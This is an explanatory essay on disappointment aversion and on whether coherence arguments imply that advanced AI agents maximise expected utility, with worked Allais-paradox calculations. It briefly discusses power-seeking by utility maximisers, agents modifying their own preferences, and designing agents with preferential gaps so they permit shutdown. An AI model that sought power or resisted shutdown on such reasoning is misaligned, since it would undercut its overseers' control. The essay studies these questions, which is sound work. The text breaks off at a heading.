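# Disappointment aversion and the argument that advanced AI agents must maximise expected utility

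## What do coherence arguments say about advanced AI agents?

Disappointment aversion is the tendency to value a gamble less because some of its outcomes would fall short of what the gamble led one to expect. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden modelled it formally in 1986 to explain how people choose under risk. Some AI safety researchers use the coherence argument to claim that any sufficiently advanced AI agent will act as if it were maximising expected utility, because an agent that does not can end up worse off by its own standards. A disappointment-averse agent does not maximise expected utility, but it can rank every gamble it meets in one consistent order, so it is a harder case for the argument than an agent with circular preferences.

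### Expected utility and its axioms

A lottery, or gamble, is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a coin toss that pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails. Expected utility theory is a rule for choosing between lotteries. The agent assigns each outcome a number, its utility, which represents how much the agent values that outcome. A lottery's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of these numbers, and the agent chooses the lottery with the highest expected utility. Utility need not be proportional to money. If $10 has a utility of 8, $5 has a utility of 5 and nothing has a utility of 0, then the coin toss has an expected utility of 4, so the agent prefers a sure $5 even though the toss also pays $5 on average.

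In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out which agents fit this description. They started from preferences between lotteries and laid down four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Between a week in Rome and a new bicycle, it either has a favourite or values the two exactly alike.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. An agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water prefers tea to water.
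- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. Someone who prefers $20 to $10, and $10 to a broken leg, will give up the $10 for a shot at $20 if the risk to the leg is small enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a given chance of X, with Z otherwise, to the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise. An agent that prefers tea to coffee prefers a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water.

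*Math for AI Safety*, by the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), restates the theorem that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function over outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The converse also holds, so an agent that breaks even one axiom is not an expected-utility maximiser.

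### The Allais problem

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two pairs of gambles that put independence under strain. In the first pair, one option is a sure $1 million. The other gives an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second pair, one option gives an 11% chance of $1 million and the other a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the sure million in the first pair and the shot at $5 million in the second. Write u for utility, and those two choices mean:

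u(1m) > 0.89 u(1m) + 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0), so 0.11 u(1m) > 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0)

0.10 u(5m) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m) + 0.89 u(0), so 0.10 u(5m) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1m)

No assignment of utilities to the prizes fits both choices, even if extra money matters less as one gets richer. Taking the sure $1 million implies that the extra $4 million adds less than a tenth of the utility that the first million adds, while choosing the chance of $5 million in the second pair implies that it adds more than a tenth.

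The clash with independence is easiest to see if 100 numbered tickets decide the prizes.

| | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, safe option | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| First pair, risky option | $1m | $5m | nothing |
| Second pair, safer option | nothing | $1m | $1m |
| Second pair, riskier option | nothing | $5m | nothing |

Within each pair, the 89 tickets pay the same whichever option the agent takes. The other 11 tickets offer the same choice in both pairs. An agent that obeys independence ignores the 89 shared tickets, so it takes the safer option both times or the riskier one both times. Allais thought it perfectly reasonable to take the safer option in one pair and the riskier one in the other, and he thought the independence axiom was at fault.

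### From axioms to predictions about AI

The coherence argument is meant to show that breaking the axioms can lead an agent into dominated strategies, and that capable machines will not tolerate this. A strategy is dominated if, by the agent's own standards, it is worse than another available strategy and better in no respect. A money pump is a sequence of offers that leads an agent into a dominated strategy, in which it knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free.

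The standard illustration uses circular preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, imagines a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. Someone then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both at no charge. The diner accepts both swaps and ends up with the original slice and one penny fewer, which is worse than refusing every offer.

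The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), set out the general argument in order to attack it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. There are theorems which show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
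3. So one will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

Thornley traces the idea to a 2007 paper on self-improving AI, in which Steve Omohundro offered to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's result from the absence of vulnerabilities alone, without assuming any axioms. Yudkowsky then did the most to develop it. His examples include circular pizza preferences, a hospital administrator who trades money for lives at inconsistent prices, and a money pump that exploits people who make the Allais choices. He presents these as illustrations of a large family of theorems that all point to expected utility, and holds that no rival theory has comparable support. He concedes in a footnote that nothing in the essay is a proof, and grants that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. But he argues that a powerful machine would still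 look coherent to humans because its lapses would be too subtle for us to spot.

Much of the case for worrying about AI relies on the conclusion that advanced agents will maximise expected utility. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) examines the claim that power is useful for almost any final goal, so capable agents will tend to seek it. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption", though the standard one in the field. The assumption matters to his framework because a maximiser ranks the options ahead of it in the same way whatever it chose earlier and whatever else it might have had. In a footnote, he names the coherence argument as a possible justification for the assumption but says he is sceptical of it.

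In September 2026, Levine still listed von Neumann and Morgenstern's result among the "coherence theorems" and gave selection against exploitable agents as one reason to expect utility maximisers. A more practical reason he gave is that developers train AI agents mainly by reinforcement learning, which scores their actions with a numerical reward and so builds an objective into training. But he warned that the trained agent often does not adopt that reward as its own goal.

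### Thornley's objection

Thornley examined the theorems that AI safety writers had cited and found that none supports the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem distinguishes agents that can be represented as maximising expected utility from those that cannot. It does not cover what happens to the others when they trade or bet. The same is true of Leonard Savage's theorem, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given, and of a similar theorem by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments do involve sure losses. If an agent's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell it a set of bets on which it must lose. But these arguments, like Cox's theorem, constrain beliefs rather than preferences.

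Yudkowsky calls Abraham Wald's complete class theorem the real argument for expected utility. Under the theorem's assumptions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances. But those assumptions include complete and transitive preferences, so the theorem cannot show that an agent needs such preferences to avoid dominated policies.

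Money-pump arguments remain, and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a book of them in 2022 that covers all four axioms. These arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions about how the agent chooses. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence also assume that the agent's preferences are complete. The case for all four axioms therefore depends on the arguments for completeness, which Thornley thinks fail.

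An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent between them, or it may have what philosophers call a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option will make it prefer that option, so if it is offered two pots of ten dollars, it will take whichever pot gains an eleventh. A preferential gap can remain after a small improvement. Someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album will probably still be unable to choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Completeness rules out these gaps, but an agent that is forced to choose can still have them, because it can pick arbitrarily.

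Suppose that an agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, and has a gap between B and each of them. It can take A at once, or move on to a choice between A− and B. Its preferences allow it to move on and then take A−, ending up with A− when it could have had A, but they don't require it to. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that the agent likes less than one it has already turned down. If the agent follows this policy and turns down A, it will then choose B, and it gives up nothing by doing so because it doesn't prefer A− to B. He proves that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

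A reader found a flaw in the original wording of the policy. An agent might turn down X for a better gamble Y, have bad luck, and then be offered a slightly worse version of X. The policy would make the agent refuse, which would be perverse. Thornley agreed, and restricted the policy to cases where no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime. He holds that, with this restriction, the first premise is provably false, because agents with gaps in their preferences are not expected-utility maximisers but can still avoid dominated strategies.

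### Replies about incomplete preferences

Several readers objected to the post's title, pointing out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is a theorem about a kind of coherence. Thornley was willing to accept their use of the term, because on any looser definition coherence theorems exist but do not establish that advanced AI agents must maximise expected utility.

Others objected to Thornley that an agent that remembers what it turned down, and acts on the memory, will behave more and more like an agent with complete preferences. Thornley accepts that this would happen after a wide enough variety of past decisions, which might take a very long time or never happen, but he does not accept that only outward behaviour matters. An agent that pays to swap vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but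 may not be if it cares about sequences of trades. To get a prediction from the coherence argument, one must first decide what the agent's preferences are about.

John Wentworth and David Lorell give the most worked-out reply on completeness in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They imagine two people who share a pizza, each with a veto over any change of topping. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. One likes anchovy less than either and the other likes it more than either, so as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and the other two. If the only swaps on offer are mushroom for anchovy and anchovy for pepperoni, one of them vetoes each swap, and the pair can stay stuck with mushroom although both would rather have pepperoni. They can do better by signing a contract in advance, in which each agrees to waive one veto with a probability set so that their overall chance of anchovy stays the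 same. The contract turns some of their chance of mushroom into a chance of pepperoni, and it fills in the missing preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any agent with missing preferences of this sort has a reason to bind or modify itself until its preferences are complete.

Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion matters in practice because Thornley had proposed building AI agents with preferential gaps so that they would let people shut them down. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) is a direct rebuttal, with theorems stating that agents with gaps need not play dominated strategies. Wentworth and Lorell's traders face random offers and accept a trade only when they prefer the new item, a rule that Thornley had already criticised as wasteful. His own agent knows what offers are coming and keeps track of what it has refused. The pizza example therefore counts against one way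 of choosing with preferential gaps, but does not show that every way is wasteful. It also shows how much Thornley's defence relies on foresight.

### Pressure without certainty

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had raised a different objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that only twitches is maximising utility if its utility function assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. If coherence is compatible with every behaviour, knowing that an agent is coherent doesn't seem to help us predict what it will do.

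Katja Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that the argument only has to shift probabilities. The twitching creature may have real preferences that conflict, which would give it a reason to change, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. In her more realistic example, a software assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes. If the assistant wants a good membership and money saved, it has traded one against the other at inconsistent rates, and it or its makers have a reason to fix that, even though one could describe it as wanting exactly that series of purchases. Grace suggests three ways this pressure towards coherence could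 act: agents may reform themselves, designers or selection may favour coherent systems, and coherent agents may outcompete the rest.

Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is. A companion page, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), lists the conditions an agent must meet before it would reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to care, take the loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to change its own preferences. The page also notes that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Grace's example of its weakness is the Allais problem, on which humans remain "insistently incoherent" after hundreds of thousands of years.

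Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reaches a similar conclusion. He also denies that every axiom is supported by a money pump, but his exception is continuity, whereas Thornley's was completeness. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid any risk of some terrible outcome, however small the risk. That may be odd, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it has no guaranteed loss. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work, at least for the purpose of modelling how an AI system behaves.

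He also doubts that advanced AI will avoid all exploitation. Company boards operate under fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when no member's own preferences are circular. Presumably the harm is small or the benefits outweigh it. A weakness does no harm until someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and is in a position to do so, and such a person usually has easier methods, such as fraud or better information about the stock market. Full coherence also takes a great deal of computation, and that effort could go into making the system better at something else.

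Bales also accepts Shah's point about triviality, that "this agent maximises expected utility" is an empty prediction until one adds something about what the agent is likely to value. He still makes a modest claim, that the need to avoid exploitation will push AI systems towards approximating expected-utility maximisers, most of all in situations that they meet often or where someone might really take advantage of them. On that view, a very capable system can go on breaching the axioms if it loses little by doing so, and one has to ask how much it would lose from each kind of breach.

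### Missing preferences and broken independence

Most of this debate concerns agents with incomplete preferences, but a disappointment-averse agent's preferences can be complete. Loomes and Sugden's model assigns every lottery a single number, with a deduction for outcomes that fall short of what the lottery led the agent to expect. Ranking lotteries by that number makes the agent's preferences complete and transitive, but they violate independence. In the first Allais pair, the riskier lottery has one losing ticket and a 99% chance of at least a million, so drawing the losing ticket would be a heavy disappointment. In the second pair, the agent would probably get nothing anyway, so drawing that ticket would be less disappointing. Independence requires the agent to ignore the 89 tickets that pay the same in both lotteries of a pair, but those tickets affect how bad the losing ticket is.

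Thornley's defence does not transfer to a disappointment-averse agent with complete preferences. An agent with a gap in its preferences can follow his policy and take B over A− without going against any preference, whereas the Allais chooser may have a strict preference at every step. Gustafsson's case for independence and Wald's theorem both assume completeness, and the Allais chooser satisfies that assumption. However, neither Allais choice is dominated on its own, because in both pairs each option pays more than the other on some tickets and less on others. Any sure loss from disappointment aversion must therefore come from a sequence of choices, such as the one Yudkowsky builds from the Allais gambles with a switch and two pennies, and whether it occurs depends on how the agent plans ahead.

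## How does the Loomes and Sugden model work?

In *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty* (1986), Loomes and Sugden define "disappointment" as the utility that an agent loses when a result is worse than it expected, and "elation" as the utility that it gains when a result is better. They wanted to predict choices such as those in the Allais paradox, and also to defend those choices as rational and dynamically consistent. David Bell had independently published a similar theory in 1985.

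### The formula

Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, surveys the alternatives to expected utility and gives the 1986 formula for the value of a lottery:

V = Σ p [u(x) + D(u(x) − U)]

The Σ means adding up the terms for all the lottery's outcomes. For each outcome x, p is its probability and u(x) is its basic utility, which is the value of the outcome taken alone. The reference point U is the lottery's expected basic utility, Σ p u(x). The disappointment function D turns the gap between what the agent got and what it expected into a gain or loss of utility.

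Chauveau and Nalpas, in *A Theory of Disappointment*, break the calculation into two steps. After the lottery, the agent's satisfaction is the basic utility of its prize, adjusted up or down by D. Before the lottery, the agent works out how satisfied it would be after each possible outcome and takes the probability-weighted average. They also list two conditions on D: D(0) is 0, so a result exactly as good as expected brings neither disappointment nor elation, and D is increasing, so a larger shortfall is always more disappointing than a smaller one.

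The earlier coin toss pays $10 on heads and nothing on tails, with basic utilities of 8 and 0, so the reference point is 4. Suppose D subtracts half a unit of utility for each unit of shortfall and adds nothing for gains. Heads then leaves the agent with 8 and tails leaves it with −2, so the toss is worth 3 instead of 4.

The reference point stays at 4 even though the agent values the toss at only 3. U is an average of basic utilities alone, so an agent that foresees disappointment does not lower its expectations. This keeps the model easy to calculate, because one can work out U first and then V.

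If D is a straight line through zero, the model reduces to expected utility theory. Suppose that D(h) = ch, where h is the gap and c is any constant. Then the total contribution of D is

Σ p c (u(x) − U) = c (Σ p u(x) − U) = c (U − U) = 0

If elation and disappointment are strictly proportional to the gap, they cancel out on average, because deviations from a mean average to zero. In the coin toss, heads adds 4c and tails subtracts 4c, with equal probability. An agent could therefore be extremely sensitive to elation and disappointment and still maximise expected utility. It departs from expected utility only if D is nonlinear.

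### The shape of the disappointment function

Loomes and Sugden's D is concave for shortfalls and convex for gains, so doubling a shortfall more than doubles the disappointment, and doubling a gain more than doubles the elation. Small surprises hardly matter in either direction.

In a lottery with a single prize, an agent with only a small chance of winning expects little, so it is barely disappointed if it loses and greatly elated if it wins. The rare, large elation outweighs the frequent, small disappointments, so the lottery is worth more than its expected basic utility. If the agent is nearly certain to win, it feels little elation when it wins and great disappointment when it loses. The disappointment then outweighs the elation, so the lottery is worth less than its expected basic utility.

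One function with this shape is D(h) = 2h³. If the prize has a basic utility of 1, a 10% chance of it is worth 0.244 instead of 0.1, and a 90% chance is worth 0.756 instead of 0.9. A sure prize has no gap between result and expectation, so it keeps its full value of 1. Like people who make the Allais choices, such an agent will give up a lot for certainty when it is available, but will choose the bigger prize when it will probably win nothing either way.

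In general, the agent becomes more averse to risk as the lotteries on offer get better. Starmer calls this pattern "fanning out", after the shape it gives to a graph of the agent's preferences. He also connects the theory to two older ones. Allais had proposed that a lottery's value depends on the variance of its utilities as well as their mean. Ole Hagen then added their skewness, which is positive when a lottery has a small chance of an unusually good result and negative when it has a small chance of an unusually bad one. With the cubic D above, the effect of disappointment and elation on a lottery's value is a measure of skewness.

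The concave part of D also has support from *Correcting expected utility comparisons between alternative outcomes*, in which Laciana fitted a model of disappointment and regret to the Allais pattern. To fit the pattern, the disappointment term had to be concave.

### The Allais choices worked through

The arithmetic is easier with a simplified D, which subtracts k for each unit of shortfall and adds nothing for gains. The value of a lottery is then

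V = U − kS

where S is the expected shortfall, the average amount by which the outcomes fall below U, counting outcomes above U as zero. The number k is the disappointment coefficient, and it was 0.5 in the coin toss above. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, also use a D made of two straight pieces, and they point out that the original papers do not require one.

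The model loses little generality by leaving out elation. Deviations from the mean average to zero, so a lottery's expected gain above U always equals its expected shortfall below U. A function that added 0.3 per unit of gain and subtracted 1.1 per unit of shortfall would therefore rank lotteries exactly as this one does with k = 0.8.

The simplification loses the curvature, so the formula is no longer sensitive to how a given shortfall is spread out. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, studied the same formula as a way of choosing investments, with money in place of utility, and compared two lotteries. One is an even chance of gaining or losing 20. The other has a 1% chance of gaining 1,000, a 1% chance of losing 1,000, and otherwise pays nothing. Both have a mean of 0 and an expected shortfall of 10, so the formula ranks them as equals.

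For the Allais gambles, suppose the basic utility of winning nothing is 0, of winning $1 million is 1 and of winning $5 million is 1.2. With k = 0.8, the four options have the following values.

| | Expected basic utility (U) | Expected shortfall (S) | Value (U − 0.8S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair: $1m for sure | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First pair: 89% $1m, 10% $5m, 1% nothing | 1.01 | 0.019 | 0.9948 |
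| Second pair: 11% chance of $1m | 0.11 | 0.0979 | 0.0317 |
| Second pair: 10% chance of $5m | 0.12 | 0.108 | 0.0336 |

The agent takes the sure million in the first pair and the chance of $5 million in the second, which are the Allais choices. Without disappointment, it would choose by the first column of numbers and take the riskier option both times, so disappointment changes only the first choice.

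The losing ticket accounts for only a little over half of the expected shortfall in the first pair's risky option. It has a probability of 1% and falls short by 1.01, so it contributes 0.0101. The other 0.0089 comes from the 89 tickets that pay $1 million, which each fall short by 0.01. The chance of $5 million raises the agent's expectations to 1.01, so even winning $1 million, by far the most likely result, is very slightly disappointing.

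The pattern does not depend on setting k to exactly 0.8. The agent takes the sure million if

1.01 − 0.019k < 1, which means that k is above about 0.53

and it takes the chance of $5 million in the second pair if

0.12 − 0.108k > 0.11 − 0.0979k, which means that k is below about 0.99

Any k between those limits produces both choices. If k is lower, the agent doesn't mind disappointment enough to give up the chance of $5 million in the first pair. If k is higher, the agent minds disappointment enough to choose the safer option in the second pair too. The cubic D from earlier also produces both choices with these utilities. Under it, the risky option in the first pair has a value of 0.991, against 1 for the sure million. In the second pair, the safer option has a value of 0.263 and the riskier one 0.369.

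Allais found a related pattern, which Starmer illustrates with smaller sums. Many people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so an expected-utility maximiser would choose the same way in both. If basic utility equals the number of dollars, the 80% chance is worth 3,200 − 640k, which is less than 3,000 when k is above about 0.31. In the second pair, the 20% chance is worth 800 − 640k and the 25% chance is worth 750 − 562.5k, so the agent prefers the 20% chance when k is below about 0.65. An agent with k = 0.6 could make these choices as well as the ones involving millions, provided that the utility of money levels off at high sums, as in the table.

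### Where the model breaks down

A large enough k leads to absurd choices. Suppose that someone offers the agent a free chance, with probability e, of a prize with a basic utility of 1, and that the agent otherwise gets nothing. The reference point is e. With probability 1 − e the agent loses and falls short by e, so the offer is worth

e − k(1 − e)e = e[1 − k(1 − e)]

With k = 2, a free 10% chance of winning is worth 0.1 × (1 − 1.8) = −0.08. Because this value is negative, the agent would refuse a free raffle ticket and would even pay a little to avoid having one. At this value of k, it would turn down any free chance of winning below 50%.

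Even if every ticket pays something, the agent may still prefer getting nothing to playing the lottery. Suppose the losing tickets pay a consolation prize with a basic utility of 0.05. The reference point is then 0.145 and the expected shortfall is 0.0855, so the lottery is worth 0.145 − 2 × 0.0855 = −0.026, which is less than the zero utility of getting nothing.

These choices violate stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Starmer notes that economists widely expect any satisfactory theory of choice to respect dominance, whether the theory describes how people choose or recommends how they should. Violations also matter for the coherence argument because, at least if one counts only the prizes, an agent that refuses a free raffle ticket makes itself worse off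 in a single choice, whereas a money pump needs a sequence of trades.

The simplified model avoids all such violations if k is no greater than 1. To prove it, start with the fact that U minus an outcome's shortfall is always the smaller of u(x) and U. If the outcome is above the reference point, the shortfall is zero and U is left. If it is below, the subtraction leaves u(x). Let M be the average of these smaller numbers over the whole lottery, so that M = U − S. Then

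V = U − kS = (1 − k)U + k(U − S) = (1 − k)U + kM

Now suppose that lottery A dominates lottery B. We can number the tickets in both lotteries so that A pays at least as much as B on every ticket and more on some, so A has the higher U. A's M is at least as high as B's, because neither u(x) nor U is lower for A on any ticket. When k is between 0 and 1, V is a weighted average of U and M. If k is below 1, U carries some weight, so A's value is higher. If k is 1, V equals M, and A's M is higher because at least one ticket that paid at least B's average under B counts for more in A's M than in B's.

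Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove the stronger result that, for k up to 1, the formula never ranks a lottery above another that every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would prefer to it. Their result concerns sums of money, but here it applies to lotteries over basic utilities instead. Chauveau (2016), in *Stochastic dominance, risk and disappointment*, notes that ordinary dominance is the same whether one measures outcomes in money or in utility, since more money always means more utility.

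The limit also cannot be higher than 1. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński's counterexample is again a choice between a small chance of winning 1 and a sure 0. For any k above 1, the agent values a 1 − 1/k chance of winning at zero, and a smaller chance at less than zero. With k = 1.25, for example, the agent would refuse a free chance of winning if that chance were below 20%.

The limit restricts how much of the Allais pattern disappointment can explain without help. If utility is linear in money, $5 million has a basic utility of 5. The risky option in the first pair then has a reference point of 1.39, and even the 89 tickets that pay $1 million fall well short of it. The expected shortfall is 0.361, so the agent takes the sure million only if

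1.39 − 0.361k < 1, which means that k is above 1.08

To also take the chance of $5 million in the second pair, the agent needs a k below about 1.11. An agent with k = 1.09 would therefore make the Allais choices, but it would also refuse any free gamble with a chance of winning below about 8%.

Repeating the calculation for other utilities shows that an agent with k of at most 1 can make both Allais choices only if the basic utility of $5 million is between 1.1 and 2.1 times that of $1 million, with the utility of winning nothing set to 0. The extra $4 million therefore adds at most 1.1 times as much utility as the first million. So the simplified model still has to assume that extra money adds less utility as one gets richer, which is how expected utility theory explains caution. But it can fit both choices with a range of utilities, while expected utility theory can't fit them with any.

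Other versions of the model have similar limits. The curved D of 1986 handles long shots better because it gives them a bonus, but it can lower a lottery's value when one of the prizes improves. For example, with D(h) = 2h³ again, a lottery with a 45% chance of 0, a 45% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of 0.5 has a value of 0.5, because it is symmetrical and disappointment and elation cancel out. If the middle prize rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the value falls to about 0.497. The better prize raises the agent's expectations by 0.01, but this makes the frequent losses more disappointing and the frequent wins less elating, which together lower the value by more than 0.01.

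Masatlioglu and Raymond found a similar limit in a rival model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which the agent compares its result with every other result the lottery could have produced. That model respects dominance only if losses count at most twice as much as gains. In the two-piece version of the Loomes and Sugden model, if gains count one for one, this is the same as requiring k to be at most 1. Masatlioglu and Raymond add that many applications of the rival model set the weight on losses at two or more.

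### Which axioms survive

The agent's preferences are complete and transitive whatever the shape of D, because the agent ranks lotteries by a single number. They are also continuous as long as D has no jumps. A small change in the probabilities then makes only a small change in U and in V, so if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when it is almost certain to give X, and worse than Y when it is almost certain to give Z.

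Independence fails in general, but it still holds among lotteries with the same expected basic utility, U. If U is fixed, u(x) + D(u(x) − U) depends only on the outcome x, so it can be treated as an ordinary utility function. Mixing two lotteries with the same U gives a third with the same U, so the agent uses the same function for the mixture. Within such a group, the agent behaves exactly like an expected-utility maximiser. It breaks independence only because its utility function changes from one group to another. In the Allais problem, changing the prize on the 89 shared tickets moves the reference point from about 1 to about 0.1.

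Loomes and Sugden proposed their formula directly, without deriving it from axioms. Chauveau and Nalpas (2010), in *Disappointment Models*, suspect that economists neglected the theory for this reason. They built a set of axioms around the idea of independence within groups. In the simplest case, where basic utility is proportional to money, there are five:

- Ordering: the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.
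- Continuity: small changes to a lottery do not make its ranking jump.
- Extremes: among lotteries with the same average, the agent likes the sure amount best, and likes least the gamble that pays only the best or the worst possible prize.
- Restricted independence: the independence axiom holds among lotteries with the same average.
- Consistency: the agent's valuations in one group of lotteries line up with its valuations in the others.

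The last axiom is needed because the first four let the agent rank the lotteries within each group sensibly without linking the groups in any particular way. Chauveau and Nalpas link them using the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as a lottery. Any lottery is also exactly as good as some mixture of the best and worst lotteries in its group. If that mixture is, say, 70% best and 30% worst, the consistency axiom requires the lottery's certainty equivalent to equal 70% of the best lottery's certainty equivalent plus 30% of the worst's.

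When utility is not proportional to money, each group consists of lotteries with the same expected basic utility instead of the same average payment. The axioms describe a broad class of models that includes Loomes and Sugden's formula, with expected utility as a special case. But Chauveau and Nalpas assume that D is concave throughout, which fits the simplified D above but excludes the 1986 version, where D is convex for elation.

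Because independence holds only within groups, the agent may care whether a coin toss decides between two lotteries it values equally. With k = 0.8, an even chance of winning 1 is worth 0.3, the same as a sure 0.3. But if the agent lets a coin toss decide which it gets, it faces a 50% chance of 0.3, a 25% chance of 1 and a 25% chance of nothing. The reference point of this combined lottery is 0.4 and its expected shortfall is 0.15, so it is worth only 0.28. The agent would therefore rather have either option than let the coin decide, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent.

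Chauveau and Nalpas use this sensitivity to mixing to measure basic utility. They show that in their version of the model, two equally good lotteries remain equally good when mixed in any proportion only if they have the same expected basic utility. An observer who doesn't know u or D in advance can therefore find out which lotteries belong to the same group by offering mixtures and seeing which ones the agent treats as equal. Enough of these comparisons determine the basic utility of any sum of money to any desired precision. The observer can then test whether the agent obeys independence within each group, as the model predicts.

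## How do other models set the reference point, and what do experiments on people show?

Loomes and Sugden's agent measures disappointment relative to the lottery's expected basic utility. Other economists chose different reference points, and the reference point affects whether the agent can prefer a dominated lottery and whether it minds letting a coin decide between two equally good lotteries. The models below all rank lotteries by a single number, so they satisfy completeness and transitivity, but they violate independence.

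### Bell: the average payout

Bell (1985), in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, starts from the thought that $10,000 feels better as the top prize in a lottery than as the lowest one. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007), in *Eliciting Gul's Theory of Disappointment Aversion by the Tradeoff Method*, give his formula for a gamble that pays x with probability p and a smaller sum y otherwise:

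V = px + (1 − p)y + (e − d)p(1 − p)(x − y)

Here each dollar of elation adds e to utility and each dollar of disappointment subtracts d. With probability p, the person wins and beats the average payout by (1 − p)(x − y). With probability 1 − p, they lose and fall short of it by p(x − y). Expected elation and expected disappointment therefore both equal p(1 − p)(x − y), so only the difference between d and e matters. For gambles like these, Bell's formula is the simplified model of the last section with dollars in place of basic utility and k = d − e, so it respects dominance only if d − e is at most 1.

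### Gul: the lottery's own value

In the model of Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, the reference point already takes disappointment into account. One can write the value of a lottery as

V = E[u] − b E[shortfall below V]

where E[u] is the expected basic utility and b is Gul's disappointment coefficient. V appears on both sides, so one has to solve for it. The coin toss from earlier pays 8 or 0 in basic utility. With b = 0.5, its value satisfies V = 4 − 0.5 × 0.5V, which gives 3.2. Tails now falls short by 3.2 instead of 4, because an agent that foresees disappointment expects less.

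With the same utilities as before for the Allais prizes (0, 1 and 1.2) and b = 2, the sure million is worth 1 and the other options are worth:

- First pair, risky option: V = 1.01 − 2 × 0.01V, so V = 1.01/1.02 = 0.990
- Second pair, safer option: V = 0.11 − 2 × 0.89V, so V = 0.11/2.78 = 0.0396
- Second pair, riskier option: V = 0.12 − 2 × 0.90V, so V = 0.12/2.80 = 0.0429

The agent makes the Allais choices. In the first pair's risky option, the 89 tickets that pay $1 million are no longer slightly disappointing, because their utility of 1 is above the reference point of 0.990. Any b above 1 produces both choices, whereas k had to stay below about 0.99. But if utility is linear in money, with $5 million worth 5, b has to exceed 39. Such an agent would value a 50% chance of $1 million at about $24,000.

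However large b is, Gul's agent never violates stochastic dominance. The reason is easiest to see in a version of the rule that Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2026), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, prove equivalent to Gul's original equation:

expected gain above V = (1 + b) × expected shortfall below V

If lottery A dominates lottery B, Gul's agent values A more highly. Measured from B's value, B's gains and shortfalls balance. Measured from the same level, A's gains are at least as large and its shortfalls no larger, with a strict improvement somewhere, so A's gains outweigh its shortfalls. Restoring the balance requires a higher level, which is A's value. For example, Gul's agent with b = 2 values a free 10% chance of winning 1 at 0.1/2.8 = 0.036, whereas an agent with k = 2 would refuse it.

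The same balance explains betweenness, the axiom that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them, or equal to both if they are equally good. If two lotteries have the same value V, both balance at V. The mixture's expected gain and shortfall are weighted averages of the two lotteries' gains and shortfalls, so it balances at V too. If A is better than B, B's shortfalls outweigh its gains when measured from A's value, and A's gains outweigh its shortfalls when measured from B's value, so the mixture balances between the two values. Independence still fails, because mixing A and B each with a third lottery can change the level from which the agent measures their outcomes.

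### Gul's value as an expectile

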